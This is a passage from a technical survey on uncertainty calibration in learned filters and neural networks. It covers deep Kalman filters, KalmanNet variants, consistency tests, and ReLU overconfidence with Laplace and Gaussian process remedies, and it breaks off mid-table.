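The transition network also errs, but in the opposite direction, by learning too much process noise. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) explains this with an analogy. If someone says a box holds a hamster and a cat jumps out, the natural conclusion is that the person was wrong. A model that cannot revise its estimate of the past has to conclude instead that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, so it overestimates how randomly the state changes.

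They confirmed this on artificial data from a linear system with four state components and process noise of variance 0.01. Training with later readings recovered the true variance, while training without them produced a variance that was much too large and a transition matrix about ten times further from the true one. Replacing the recognition network with exact Kalman smoothing did not change the results of training with later readings, so the errors came from the missing information rather than the neural network. The same model can thus be overconfident about the present state and underconfident about how the state will change.

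### Rotated digits and patient records

Krishnan and colleagues first tested their model on sequences of five images of a handwritten digit. The actions were rotations, and the readings were the rotated images with up to 20% of their pixels flipped. In each sequence, a small square also appeared in the top-left corner of three consecutive images, starting at a random time. The square represented an illness, such as seasonal flu, that lasts a while and does not depend on treatment.

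The smaller dataset had about 40,000 training sequences, made from one example each of the digits 1 and 5. The recognition network given the whole sequence had the best test log-likelihood. The one given only the current image did poorly, even with extra layers, and models trained with it could generate rotating digits but not the squares. The network given neighbouring images had a better log-likelihood than the forward-reading one, but its model also failed to generate the run of three squares, while the forward-reading network's model succeeded. In this comparison, a better likelihood did not mean a better model of how the sequence unfolds.

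Using a larger dataset with many handwriting styles, Krishnan and colleagues tested the model on 1s and 5s in styles it had not been trained on. It reconstructed most of them as similar digits from the training set. They saw this as a promising way to find patients who resemble a new one. It is a drawback for judging uncertainty, because the familiar-looking output gives no sign that the input was unfamiliar.

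The medical experiment used insurance records of 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients, covering four and a half years in three-month steps. The readings included diagnoses, blood glucose and A1c (a blood protein whose level is high in diabetes). The actions were prescriptions for nine diabetes drugs. Doctors test patients more often when they suspect diabetes, so the model included a variable for whether each test took place.

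Krishnan and colleagues then asked what would have happened without medication. They took 800 patients whose first diabetes drug was metformin and estimated each patient's state up to the first prescription. From there, they used the model to generate two futures, one with the drugs the patient received and one with none. In the futures without drugs, many more patients had high glucose or an A1c above 8%.

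Doctors would expect an effect in that direction, but its size is hard to check because no record shows what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. The equations also allow the process noise to vary, but Krishnan and colleagues fitted one fixed set of transition variances for this experiment, so the noise was the same for every patient, condition and drug.

The main text and appendix report test log-likelihoods, reconstructions, generated samples and these curves, but not interval coverage or any other measure of calibration.

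### Matching the posterior's structure

Although the 2015 proof calls for the previous state as an input, none of the four recognition networks in the experiments used it. They gave each state its own distribution, independent of its neighbours. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag corrected this in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (2016) and renamed the models deep Markov models. Their preferred network combines the previous state with a summary of the current and later readings.

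They first tested it on a problem where the exact answer is available. They fixed a linear model with process noise of variance 10 and readings equal to half the state plus noise of variance 20, and trained only the recognition networks. The new network's estimates became as accurate as those of an exact Kalman smoother. Its ELBO also reached the true log-likelihood, which means that its variances were right as well as its means.

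A network that used all the readings but treated the states as independent often came close in accuracy. Its bound stayed loose, though, because such an approximation gives each state the variance it would have if its neighbours were known exactly. In this linear model, the exact variance in the middle of a long sequence is 13.9, but the best independent approximation has a variance of 4.7. Its means are correct, so comparing errors alone would not reveal that its 90% intervals would contain only about 66% of the true states.

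Krishnan and colleagues also trained the full model on four music datasets that list which of 88 piano notes are sounding at each moment. Only the recognition network differed between runs.

| Test NLL per time step | Bach chorales | Nottingham | Piano | MuseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, current and later readings | 6.61 | 3.14 | 8.47 | 7.28 |
| Previous state, all readings | 6.63 | 3.25 | 8.41 | 7.13 |
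| Previous state, readings so far | 7.02 | 3.45 | 9.38 | 8.30 |
| All readings, no previous state | 6.70 | 3.27 | 9.19 | 8.76 |

Dropping later readings raised the loss on all four collections. Dropping the previous state made a large difference on two of them and little difference on the others. Once the network had the previous state, earlier readings added almost nothing, as the proof implies. Leaving them out halved the size of the network.

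A second medical experiment, with 5,000 diabetic patients, gave similar curves for treatment with and without drugs. Each simulated future started from the mean of the patient's estimated state, so the forecast left out uncertainty about the patient's condition at the time of prescription. For the artificial data, Krishnan and colleagues plotted bands of one standard deviation around the estimated states but did not report how often the true states fell inside them.

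### Inferring the noise instead of the state

A well-fitted distribution over the hidden state is of limited use if the state leaves out something important. Karl, Soelch and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Bayes Filters*, argued that this happens in deep Kalman filters. A single image of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed. Since the recognition network sets the states directly, it can output states that reproduce each image well but omit speed, and the transition network then has to predict the next state from them.

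Their remedy was to have the recognition network output only the process noise $w_t$. The transition computes the state from the previous one:

$$z_{t+1} = A_t z_t + B_t u_t + C_t w_t$$

The matrices are weighted mixtures of several learned sets, and the weights depend on the current state and action. The gradient from an error in reproducing a later image now flows back through every earlier transition, which pushes the model to store in each state the information needed for the next steps.

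Karl and colleagues trained both models on 500 sequences of 15 small images of a pendulum, then tried to recover its true angle and speed from the learned states with linear regression. This worked for the angle with both models. For speed, the regression explained 92% of the variance with the new filter but only 3.5% with the deep Kalman filter. The average lower bounds on the log-likelihood were much closer, at 798.6 and 784.7 respectively.

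If the hidden state omits a relevant variable, the model's uncertainty includes predictable variation as well as randomness. For example, if the state contains only a pendulum's angle, two pendulums at the same angle but swinging in opposite directions have the same state. The model has to treat the difference in their next positions as process noise, although a state that included velocity would predict most of it.

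The new filter still has the problem that Bayer and colleagues identified, because after the first step its recognition network uses only the next reading and not the ones after it.

### Keeping part of the inference exact

Fraccaro, Kamronn and colleagues (2017), in *A Disentangled Recognition and Nonlinear Dynamics Model for Unsupervised Learning*, restored the classical Kalman filter inside a neural model they called the Kalman variational autoencoder. One network compresses each video frame $x_t$ into a few numbers $a_t$, such as a ball's position, and another reconstructs the frame from them. A linear model with normally distributed noise then uses $a_t$ as its measurement to track a hidden state $z_t$, which can also include velocity.

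Real motion is rarely linear. For example, a ball reverses direction when it hits a wall. The model handles this by mixing several sets of matrices, using weights that a recurrent network computes from earlier frames. For a ball in a box, it learned one set for free movement, one for the side walls and one for the top and bottom. Because the matrices do not depend on $z_t$, the relationship between successive states stays linear, so Kalman smoothing gives the exact posterior over the states for a given sequence of compressed frames.

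Only the compression is now approximate. On the pendulum data, the average lower bound rose to 807 or 810, depending on the type of network, compared with the 798.6 and 784.7 that Karl and colleagues had reported. A lower bound can rise because the model fits better or because the inference is tighter, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The main benefit is handling missing data. A recurrent network can only fill a gap by predicting forwards, whereas smoothing also uses the frames after the gap. When Fraccaro and colleagues removed frames from the middle of videos of a bouncing ball, smoothing restored them far better than the other methods. Smoothing is no longer exact when frames are missing, because the mixing weights depend on those frames and the model has to estimate them first. In one of their examples, the forward prediction was so poor that smoothing could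 not recover the true path.

During training, Fraccaro and colleagues multiplied the reconstruction term by 0.3, which weakens the link between this model's variances and its real uncertainty. The scaling treats each frame as if it contained less than a third of its actual information, so the distributions over compressed frames should be too wide. Dividing the penalty in variational dropout has the opposite effect.

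The noise variances of the linear part are also fixed, so a blurred frame counts for as much as a sharp one when the smoother computes its variances, just as the reading of 100 did in the classical filter. The recurrent Kalman network, described in *Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (Shaj Kumar, 2024), avoids this because its encoder gives each compressed reading its own variance. If the reading of 14 in the worked example had a variance of 45 instead of 5, the gain would be 0.1, and the new estimate would be 10.4 with a variance of 4.5. The design works only if the encoder has learned to give poor readings large variances.

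### Uncertainty about the state and about the weights

All these models represent uncertainty about the hidden state given the learned dynamics. With one partial exception, they do not account for error in the weights that define those dynamics.

The classical filter can misjudge its uncertainty when its model is wrong. In the worked example, the model assumes that the state has no trend. If the true state rises by 3 at every step, the estimate eventually lags behind it by 5.4 on average, but the filter's standard deviation still settles at 1.3, as it does when there is no trend.

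Leaving out weight uncertainty matters most for forecasts. Suppose the training data leave two transition models equally plausible, one with no trend and one with a rise of 3 per step. Starting from the estimate of 12 with variance 2.5, each model forecasts the state ten steps ahead with a variance of 12.5. But their mean forecasts are 12 and 42, and this disagreement adds 225 to the variance. The variance from process noise grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the variance from the disagreement grows with the square of that number, so weight uncertainty can account for most of the variance in a long forecast even if it is negligible one step ahead.

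Frequent measurements hide such errors by correcting the estimated state. *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026) compares several learned filters on a simulated building frame in an earthquake. When the filters forecast motion without new measurements, their errors were about three to five times as large as when they reconstructed it from measurements. The paper still lists the calibration of uncertainty among the open challenges for these methods.

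*Deterministic Approximations for Deep State-Space Models* (Look, 2023) uses traffic to illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When a car approaches a junction without signalling, no amount of training data reveals which way this driver will turn. That uncertainty is aleatoric, and a noisy hidden state can represent it. A kind of junction that never appeared in the training data creates epistemic uncertainty, which requires a distribution over the weights. The division is imperfect because more readings from the same car reduce uncertainty about its state, although more data from other cars do not.

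The filter of Karl and colleagues is the partial exception, because it gives the sets of transition matrices a distribution of their own. The network that mixes those sets still has fixed weights, and the experiments did not test whether the distribution reflected what the model had yet to learn.

*Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (2023) puts a distribution over the weights of the whole transition network. Predictions then have to average over possible states and possible weights, which takes a lot of computation when done by sampling. The method instead passes means and variances through the network layer by layer and from one time step to the next, treating the result as normally distributed.

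Becker and Neumann combined Kalman smoothing of the state with MC dropout in the transition network, and used the result as the internal model of simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Smoothing alone removed the excess process noise but made the robots perform worse than with the standard model. With dropout added, they performed as well as with the standard model on the standard tasks, and better when objects blocked the camera or images were missing. Becker and Neumann suggest that the excess noise had substituted for weight uncertainty by discouraging the robots from relying too much on a model trained on limited experience.

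## When a learned filter's error estimates can be trusted

The variance a Kalman filter computes is right only if its model is right. A learned filter replaces part of that model with a neural network, so its variances need checking against its actual errors. Classical filtering already had a test for this, called consistency.

### Consistency, and how a wrong model breaks it

A filter is consistent if its errors are as large as its reported variances imply. For a state with one component, the squared error divided by the reported variance should average 1. For a state with $d$ components, the corresponding quantity is

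$$D^2 = (z-\hat{z})^\top P^{-1}(z-\hat{z})$$

where $z$ is the true state, $\hat{z}$ the estimate and $P$ the reported covariance matrix. A consistent filter has an average $D^2$ of $d$, or 1 per dimension. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious.

In the previous section's example, an estimate had variance 4, the filter assumed process noise of variance 1, and the reading had noise of variance 5. The gain was 0.5 and the filter reported a variance of 2.5. Suppose the true process noise has variance 10. For any gain $K$, the actual error variance after the reading is

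$$(1-K)^2(P+Q) + K^2R$$

with the true values of $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Here that is 0.25 × 14 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.75, so the ratio of squared error to reported variance averages 1.9 instead of 1. A nominal 90% interval covers about 77% of the true states. The filter is also less accurate than it could be, since a gain of 0.74 would have brought the error variance down to 3.68.

The mistake compounds as more readings arrive. The reported variance settles at 1.79 and the actual error variance at 8.1, so the 90% interval contains the true value only about 56% of the time.

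A filter's reported variances can be wrong even when the ratio of actual to reported variance averages 1. If the errors always have variance 1 and the filter reports 2/3 half the time and 2 the other half, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1. Coverage can mislead in the same way. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a filter that reports zero variance 5% of the time and infinite variance otherwise, which has exactly 95% coverage but useless intervals. Kuang and Lin therefore recommend also scoring filters by the log-likelihood of the true state, which penalises reported variances that are too small as well as those that are too large.

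### Checking a filter without the true state

The true state is rarely available once a filter is in use, but the filter can still be checked against its readings. It predicts each reading before it arrives, with variance $P+Q+R$, and the squared gap between prediction and reading should match that variance on average. In the example, the filter expects a variance of 10 and the actual variance is 19. The ratio of actual to expected variance is therefore also 1.9, which shows that the filter's predicted variance is too small.

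However, errors in the two noise variances can cancel. If the filter assumes a process noise variance of 1 and a measurement noise variance of 14, when the true values are 10 and 5, it predicts a variance of 19 for the gap between prediction and reading, which matches the actual variance. But its gain of 0.26 is too low, and it reports an error variance of 3.68 for its state estimate when the actual one is 7.95. So a filter can pass the test on readings even when its state estimates are inconsistent. A longer record might reveal the problem, because a correct filter's successive gaps are uncorrelated.

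### Learning the gain when the motion is roughly known

KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the Kalman filter's structure but learns the gain. It predicts the next state and reading from a user-supplied model, which may be approximate. A recurrent network then computes the gain from recent changes in the readings and estimates, and the filter corrects its prediction as usual. Training minimises the squared error against true states, so the user doesn't need to know the noise variances. But KalmanNet doesn't compute the variances that a classical filter tracks, so it provides no estimate of its own error.

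Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models*, showed that the gain itself can supply one. The idea is simplest for a single state that an instrument measures directly. Let $M$ be the error variance just before a reading. The best gain is $K = M/(M+R)$, which can be solved for $M$:

$$M = \frac{KR}{1-K}, \qquad \text{error variance after the reading} = (1-K)M = KR$$

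In the example with true process noise of 10, multiplying the best gain of 0.74 by the measurement noise of 5 gives 3.68, the correct error variance. The process noise does not appear in the formula, but the right gain, learned from data, already reflects it.

The method needs an exact observation model and known measurement noise, though KalmanNet needs neither for tracking alone. It also needs at least as many measurements as states, and the measurements must determine every state. For example, if a sensor measures only position, the method cannot estimate the error in velocity.

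Klein and colleagues tested the formula on a single state that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, with process and measurement noise of variance 1. KalmanNet's predicted error matched that of a Kalman filter given the correct model. They then gave both filters the wrong factor, 0.5. KalmanNet's predicted error stayed close to its actual error, while the Kalman filter underestimated its own error.

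This follows from the filter equations. Over a long sequence, the misinformed Kalman filter computes an error variance of 0.53, but the actual error variance is 0.89. With the same wrong factor and a gain of 0.71, the formula would give 0.71, which matches the actual error variance. KalmanNet can learn such a gain, even though its model of the motion is wrong, because its training data come from the true system.

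Klein and colleagues also tested KalmanNet on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. The baseline was an extended Kalman filter, which replaces each curved function with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate. KalmanNet was more accurate and predicted its error fairly well, while the extended filter overestimated its error. They compared predicted and actual error in plots and did not measure coverage.

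The formula fails if training has not found the best gain. In the example, a network stuck at a gain of 0.5 would report a variance of 2.5 when the actual variance is 4.75. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (Dahan, Revach and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the general formula, which holds for any gain, when the gain may not be optimal. This makes no difference for KalmanNet with a single state, because the general formula needs $M$, and recovering $M$ from the gain already assumes that the gain is optimal. The general formula can help with Split-KalmanNet, a variant that separately estimates the variance before each reading.

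### Putting randomness into the gain

Dahan and colleagues compared what different filters have to know in order to report their error:

| Filter | Motion model | Observation model | Measurement noise | Process noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | Exact | Exact | Known | Known |
| KalmanNet | Approximate | Exact | Known | Not needed |
| Split-KalmanNet | Approximate | Exact | Not needed | Not needed |
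| Bayesian KalmanNet | Approximate | Approximate | Not needed | Not needed |
| Networks with an extra output for the variance | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Bayesian KalmanNet applies dropout inside the network that computes the gain and learns the dropout rates. At each step it runs several random versions of the network, averages their state estimates, and uses the spread of those estimates as the error covariance.

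The spread between networks would normally represent only epistemic uncertainty. Dahan and colleagues want it to cover noise in the system as well, so they add the absolute difference between the reported variance and the squared error to the training loss. This choice is questionable because the average absolute difference is smallest when the reported variance equals the median squared error, which for normally distributed errors is only 0.45 times the true variance. By itself, this term would lead to 90% intervals that cover only about 73% of the true states. The log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which they also consider for other filters, does not have this problem.

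The spread between versions of the network can also understate the uncertainty. In the published algorithm, every version starts from the same previous estimate, so the versions differ only in their gains. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading 4 above the prediction gives a reported standard deviation of 0.4, but a reading that matches the prediction gives zero, even though the state is still uncertain. Running each version as a separate filter would reduce this problem, because earlier differences between their estimates would carry over from step to step.

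Dahan and colleagues tested Bayesian KalmanNet on synthetic data and a simulated navigation problem. They measured the average absolute gap between the reported and actual variance, which does not show whether a filter was overconfident or too cautious. They report that Bayesian KalmanNet predicted its error reliably whether or not the motion model was accurate. Filters built around the Kalman equations also gave more reliable error estimates than black-box networks with an extra output for the variance.

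That last result bears on the recurrent Kalman network from the previous section, whose encoder gives each reading its own variance. The design, described in *Recurrent Kalman Networks* (2019), also learns the motion and simplifies the covariance matrix so that each update needs only arithmetic on single numbers. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the true states. The network outperformed standard recurrent networks at estimating states, and the paper calls its uncertainty estimates "reasonable". Dahan and colleagues class it with the black-box designs, which they found often tracked inaccurately and predicted their errors poorly, even with a loss meant to prevent this.

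### Carrying uncertainty through a learned model

Even if a network models the motion perfectly, the filter must still work out how uncertain the network's output is when its input is uncertain. An extended Kalman filter does this using the network's slope at the current estimate. An unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the network and computes the mean and covariance of the outputs.

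Kuang and Lin calculate the mean and covariance one layer at a time. They use networks whose units apply a sine function, because the result has an exact formula. If a unit's input is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$, the mean of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sin(a)] = e^{-\nu/2}\sin(\mu)$$

A similar formula gives the covariances. The only approximation is to treat each layer's output as normal before passing it to the next layer.

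Approximating a unit by its slope can cause large errors. Suppose the input to a sine unit has mean $\pi/2$ and variance 1. The sine function is flat at $\pi/2$, so an extended Kalman filter would give an output of exactly 1, with zero variance. The actual output has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.45.

In one comparison, the state has five components that follow a known linear model, and a known but strongly curved function produces three readings from them. When the filters used the whole sequence of readings, the slope method's 95% regions covered 74% of the true states, compared with 94% for the unscented method and 97% for the layer-by-layer method. The unscented method's coverage was slightly closer to 95%, but its regions were larger than the layer-by-layer method's.

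Kuang and Lin trained a network on 200,000 true states of the Lorenz system to learn its motion. The filters then received a noisy reading of only one of the three variables, once per time unit, which is roughly one full orbit. Earlier studies had used steps of 0.01 time units or less, over which the motion is nearly linear. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% regions and the root-mean-square error.

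| Method | Coverage before each reading | Coverage after it | Error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (extended) | 5.9% | 6.1% | 71.1 |
| Chosen points (unscented) | 50.5% | 53.5% | 12.6 |
| Layer by layer | 98.5% | 97.9% | 9.8 |

A method that in effect ignored the readings had an error of 20.1, so the extended filter was much worse than no filter. All three methods used the same trained network to model the motion, so the failures came from how the filters handled uncertainty.

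The layer-by-layer result is strong evidence of calibration, but the test conditions were favourable. The test data came from the same system as the training data. Kuang and Lin also set the process noise from the network's errors in predicting its training states, so the reported variance includes the network's typical error on familiar data. The weights are single fitted values, and nothing in the method would widen the regions if the system changed.

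### A Bayesian network as the predictor

*Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (Gupta and Guven, 2026) instead puts a distribution over the predictor's weights. Its Bayesian neural Kalman filter estimates a drone's position from radar readings. The network makes 100 predictions with weights drawn from that distribution. The mean and spread of these predictions become the estimate and covariance, which a standard Kalman correction then updates.

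The experiments used simulated flights with known positions and three levels of radar noise, and some left out a quarter or half of the readings. The baselines were extended and unscented Kalman filters. The table gives the average distance between true and estimated position, scaled by the reported covariance.

| Scaled distance | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 3.57 | 9.96 | 9.35 |
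| Unscented Kalman filter | 3.45 | 12.10 | 25.17 |
| Bayesian network without correction | 6.20 | 6.23 | 8.94 |
| Bayesian neural Kalman filter | 1.72 | 5.43 | 5.68 |

Gupta and Guven define consistency by the squared distance, which should average 3 in three dimensions, but they label these results "distance". If the values are squared, the new filter was too cautious at low noise. If they are not, a consistent filter would average about 1.6, and the new filter was close to that at low noise. On either reading, it was overconfident at medium and high noise, though less so than the baselines. These figures do not support Gupta and Guven's conclusion that the filter's uncertainty is well calibrated.

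The gain in accuracy is clearer. At high noise the average error fell from 35.2 metres with the extended filter to 8.6 metres, but at low noise it rose from 0.33 to 1.05 metres.

The design may contribute to the overconfidence. The network uses the radar readings as inputs, and the correction step then takes its measurement from the same readings, so the filter counts that information twice. In the original example, where the filter's assumptions were correct, using the reading once left a variance of 2.5. If the filter treats the same reading as a second, independent one, it calculates a variance of 1.67, but the actual error variance rises to 2.78. The training loss, a squared error plus a KL penalty, also has no term that matches the spread of the predictions to the size of the errors.

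### Learning unknown motion in a lifted space

*Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) extended KalmanNet to systems for which not even an approximate model of the motion is available. The method adds functions of the state as extra variables until the motion becomes linear, an idea from Koopman operator theory. For example, suppose that at each step $a$ becomes $0.5a$ and $b$ becomes $0.9b + a^2$. The rule for $b$ is not linear, but with $c = a^2$ as a third variable, $b$ becomes $0.9b + c$ and $c$ becomes $0.25c$, so every rule is linear.

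Most systems have no exact set of extra variables this small. Oh and colleagues therefore had a network learn an approximate set from true states. They then trained two more networks to correct the remaining prediction error and compute the gain. They tested the filter on circular motion, the Lorenz system and real drone flights. On three test flights, its position error was 11.1 cm, compared with 15.5 cm for a hand-tuned extended Kalman filter and 13.2 cm for a version of KalmanNet with a fixed linear model of the motion.

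All the results are squared errors or their square roots. The filter outputs no covariance, so there is no stated uncertainty to check. A user who knew the measurement noise could try to recover the position error from the gain, as Klein and colleagues did. The velocity error would remain unknown, because the drone's sensors measure only differences in distance.

### Training on readings alone

Training any of the learned filters so far requires true states, which usually come from a simulator or an expensive reference system. Without true states, a model has to learn the noise from the readings, and errors in its inference can distort what it learns.

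The excess process noise that Becker and Neumann found, described in the previous section, is one such distortion. It arose in recurrent state-space models, which some robots use to plan by simulating the results of their actions. The filter equations show why the fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a filter assumes process noise of 10 when the true value is 1, the reverse of the earlier mistake. After a reading, it reports a variance of 3.68 when the actual variance is 3.06, and its 90% interval contains the true state about 93% of the time. But a robot that plans ahead relies on forecasts made without new readings. Ten steps ahead, the filter reports a variance of about 104 when the actual variance is 13, so its intervals are 2.8 times as wide as they should be.

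The proposed replacement, the variational recurrent Kalman network, combines Kalman smoothing with MC dropout. Like the recurrent Kalman network, it gives each reading its own variance. A network computes a linear approximation of the motion around the current estimate, so the usual smoothing formulas can use later readings during training without extra learned parts. In live use, the model only filters. It skips the correction when a reading is missing and applies one correction per sensor when several sensors give readings at once.

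This structure seems to matter as much as the use of later readings. When Becker and Neumann gave the standard model a second recurrent network that read the sequence backwards, the robots earned less reward, and adding dropout did not help. They judged the models on these tasks by reward because they had found predictive accuracy a poor guide to robot performance. Reward does not measure whether the variances are right. Becker and Neumann's direct evidence on variance comes from the small linear system in the previous section, where the true process noise was known.

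Other filters trained on readings also need the user to supply the measurement noise. One is DANSE, described by Oh and colleagues, which predicts a normal distribution for the next state from past readings. It can train without true states by maximising the likelihood of the readings. That likelihood depends on the state variance and the measurement noise together, so if the user sets the measurement noise too high, training can compensate by making the state variance too low. The same cancellation occurred in the filter that assumed a measurement noise of 14.

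### Real radar and unfamiliar driving

In most of these experiments, the test data came from the same source as the training data. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) tested KalmanNet on real car radar data under changed conditions. The Mercedes-Benz team trained it on about 5,000 sequences from a public dataset, then used it to track a vehicle on two new drives with precise position records. The vehicle drove a figure of eight in one and followed a road ahead of the radar-equipped car in the other.

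The baseline was an interacting multiple model filter, a classical method that runs several Kalman filters with different models of motion and weights them by how well they predict the readings. Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune it for these drives. On the figure of eight, KalmanNet's position error was 14% higher than the baseline's and its velocity error was 2.3 times as high. On the road, the position errors were nearly equal, but KalmanNet's velocity error was 3.5 times as high. KalmanNet's training loss covered only position, which may explain part of the difference.

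Mehrfard and colleagues measured both filters' consistency on the figure of eight. Both filters' scaled errors were mostly above the 95% range for a consistent filter, so both underestimated their errors. KalmanNet's scaled errors were inside the range more often than the classical filter's but fluctuated strongly. The filters differed more clearly in the test on readings, where the classical filter's values stayed within the range for most of the drive and most of KalmanNet's were far above it.

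The classical filter's error estimates were therefore about right for its predictions of the radar readings, but too low for its estimates of the vehicle's state. Incorrect noise variances could produce this pattern if their errors cancelled out. So could an error shared by successive readings, for example if the radar kept reflecting off the same corner of the vehicle instead of its centre.

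## Uncertainty far from the training data and Gaussian process output layers

Good calibration on familiar data does not carry over to inputs unlike the training set. Many standard classifiers become more confident as an input moves away from their training data because of the arithmetic in their layers.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). As long as the same units stay positive, every layer is a linear function plus an offset, and so is the whole network. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each one the logits are

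$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

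where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The gap grows in proportion to distance, so the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every ray, provided that no region has two identical rows in $V$, which would be very unlikely in a trained network.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing a growing logit gap by a fixed number leaves it growing. Suppose the gap in a two-class network rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. Confidence reaches 99.3% at distance 10. With a temperature of 3, confidence is 84% at distance 10 and reaches 99.3% at distance 30.

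Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by multiplying images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Real pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But when they brought the enlarged noise back into that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

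Ordinary photographs cause a milder version of the problem. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on the house numbers in SVHN, which belong to none of its classes. Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to maximize its confidence. This lowered its confidence on house numbers to 26% without raising its test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, its confidence was still 76%.

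They also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. These networks compute each logit as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$, centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from every example, all of these functions are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and every class gets about the same probability.

### A normal distribution over the last layer

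A remedy that takes less computation and needs no retraining is to treat only the last layer of a trained ReLU network as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used a Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small.

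For features $\phi$, mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit of a two-class network has mean $m = \mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. Averaging the predicted probability over that distribution gives approximately

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the averaged confidence is about 0.83, whereas the trained weights alone give 0.99995. If the input moves twice as far out, the mean and the standard deviation both double to 20, and the confidence stays at 0.83.

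Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence along any ray approaches a limit no higher than

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The theorem does not promise that confidence falls to 0.5, which would be the right answer for an input that tells the network nothing. The limit can even be indistinguishable from 1. If $\mu$ has length 5 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the bound is $\sigma(80)$. The proof also covers only two classes, and it does not establish calibration at moderate distances, where a blurred photograph or a new kind of object would lie.

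The experiments included networks with ten or more classes. These are average confidences for two of them:

| Training set | Test images | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
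| MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 66.3% | 75.2% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The last-layer posterior almost removed the false confidence on distant noise for CIFAR-10 and did nearly as well for SVHN and CIFAR-100, but had no effect for MNIST. An approximate posterior over all layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. The noise tests also favour the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly by how uncertain it made the network's predictions on noise images.

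The gain was smaller on real photographs. The chance that the CIFAR-10 network was less confident about a house number than about a CIFAR-10 test image rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. The method also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% in a two-class test with the pair of MNIST digits that are hardest to tell apart. The new confidence was almost certainly far too low, because the method leaves the predicted classes unchanged and LeNet misclassifies under 1% of MNIST digits overall.

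Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance grows. With finitely many ReLU features, the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. They added a random function with zero mean and variance that grows with the cube of distance. In one dimension, that variance can be $r^3/3$ at distance $r$. If the logit's original mean and standard deviation both equal $r$, the averaged confidence falls to 0.68 at distance 10 and 0.57 at distance 100, and approaches 0.5 as distance increases further.

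The added variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie, so it barely changes predictions there. The guarantee also extends to more than two classes, but it still applies only in the limit of infinite distance.

### Gaussian processes

The added random function is a Gaussian process, and a Gaussian process can also replace the output layer altogether. The simplest case has one training point and a squared exponential kernel. Before any data, the function has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, and its values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have covariance $e^{-d^2/2}$. If a noise-free observation gives the value $y$ at one input, then at distance $d$ from it

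$$\text{mean} = y\,e^{-d^2/2}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

For an observed value of 2, this gives:

| Distance from the training point | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
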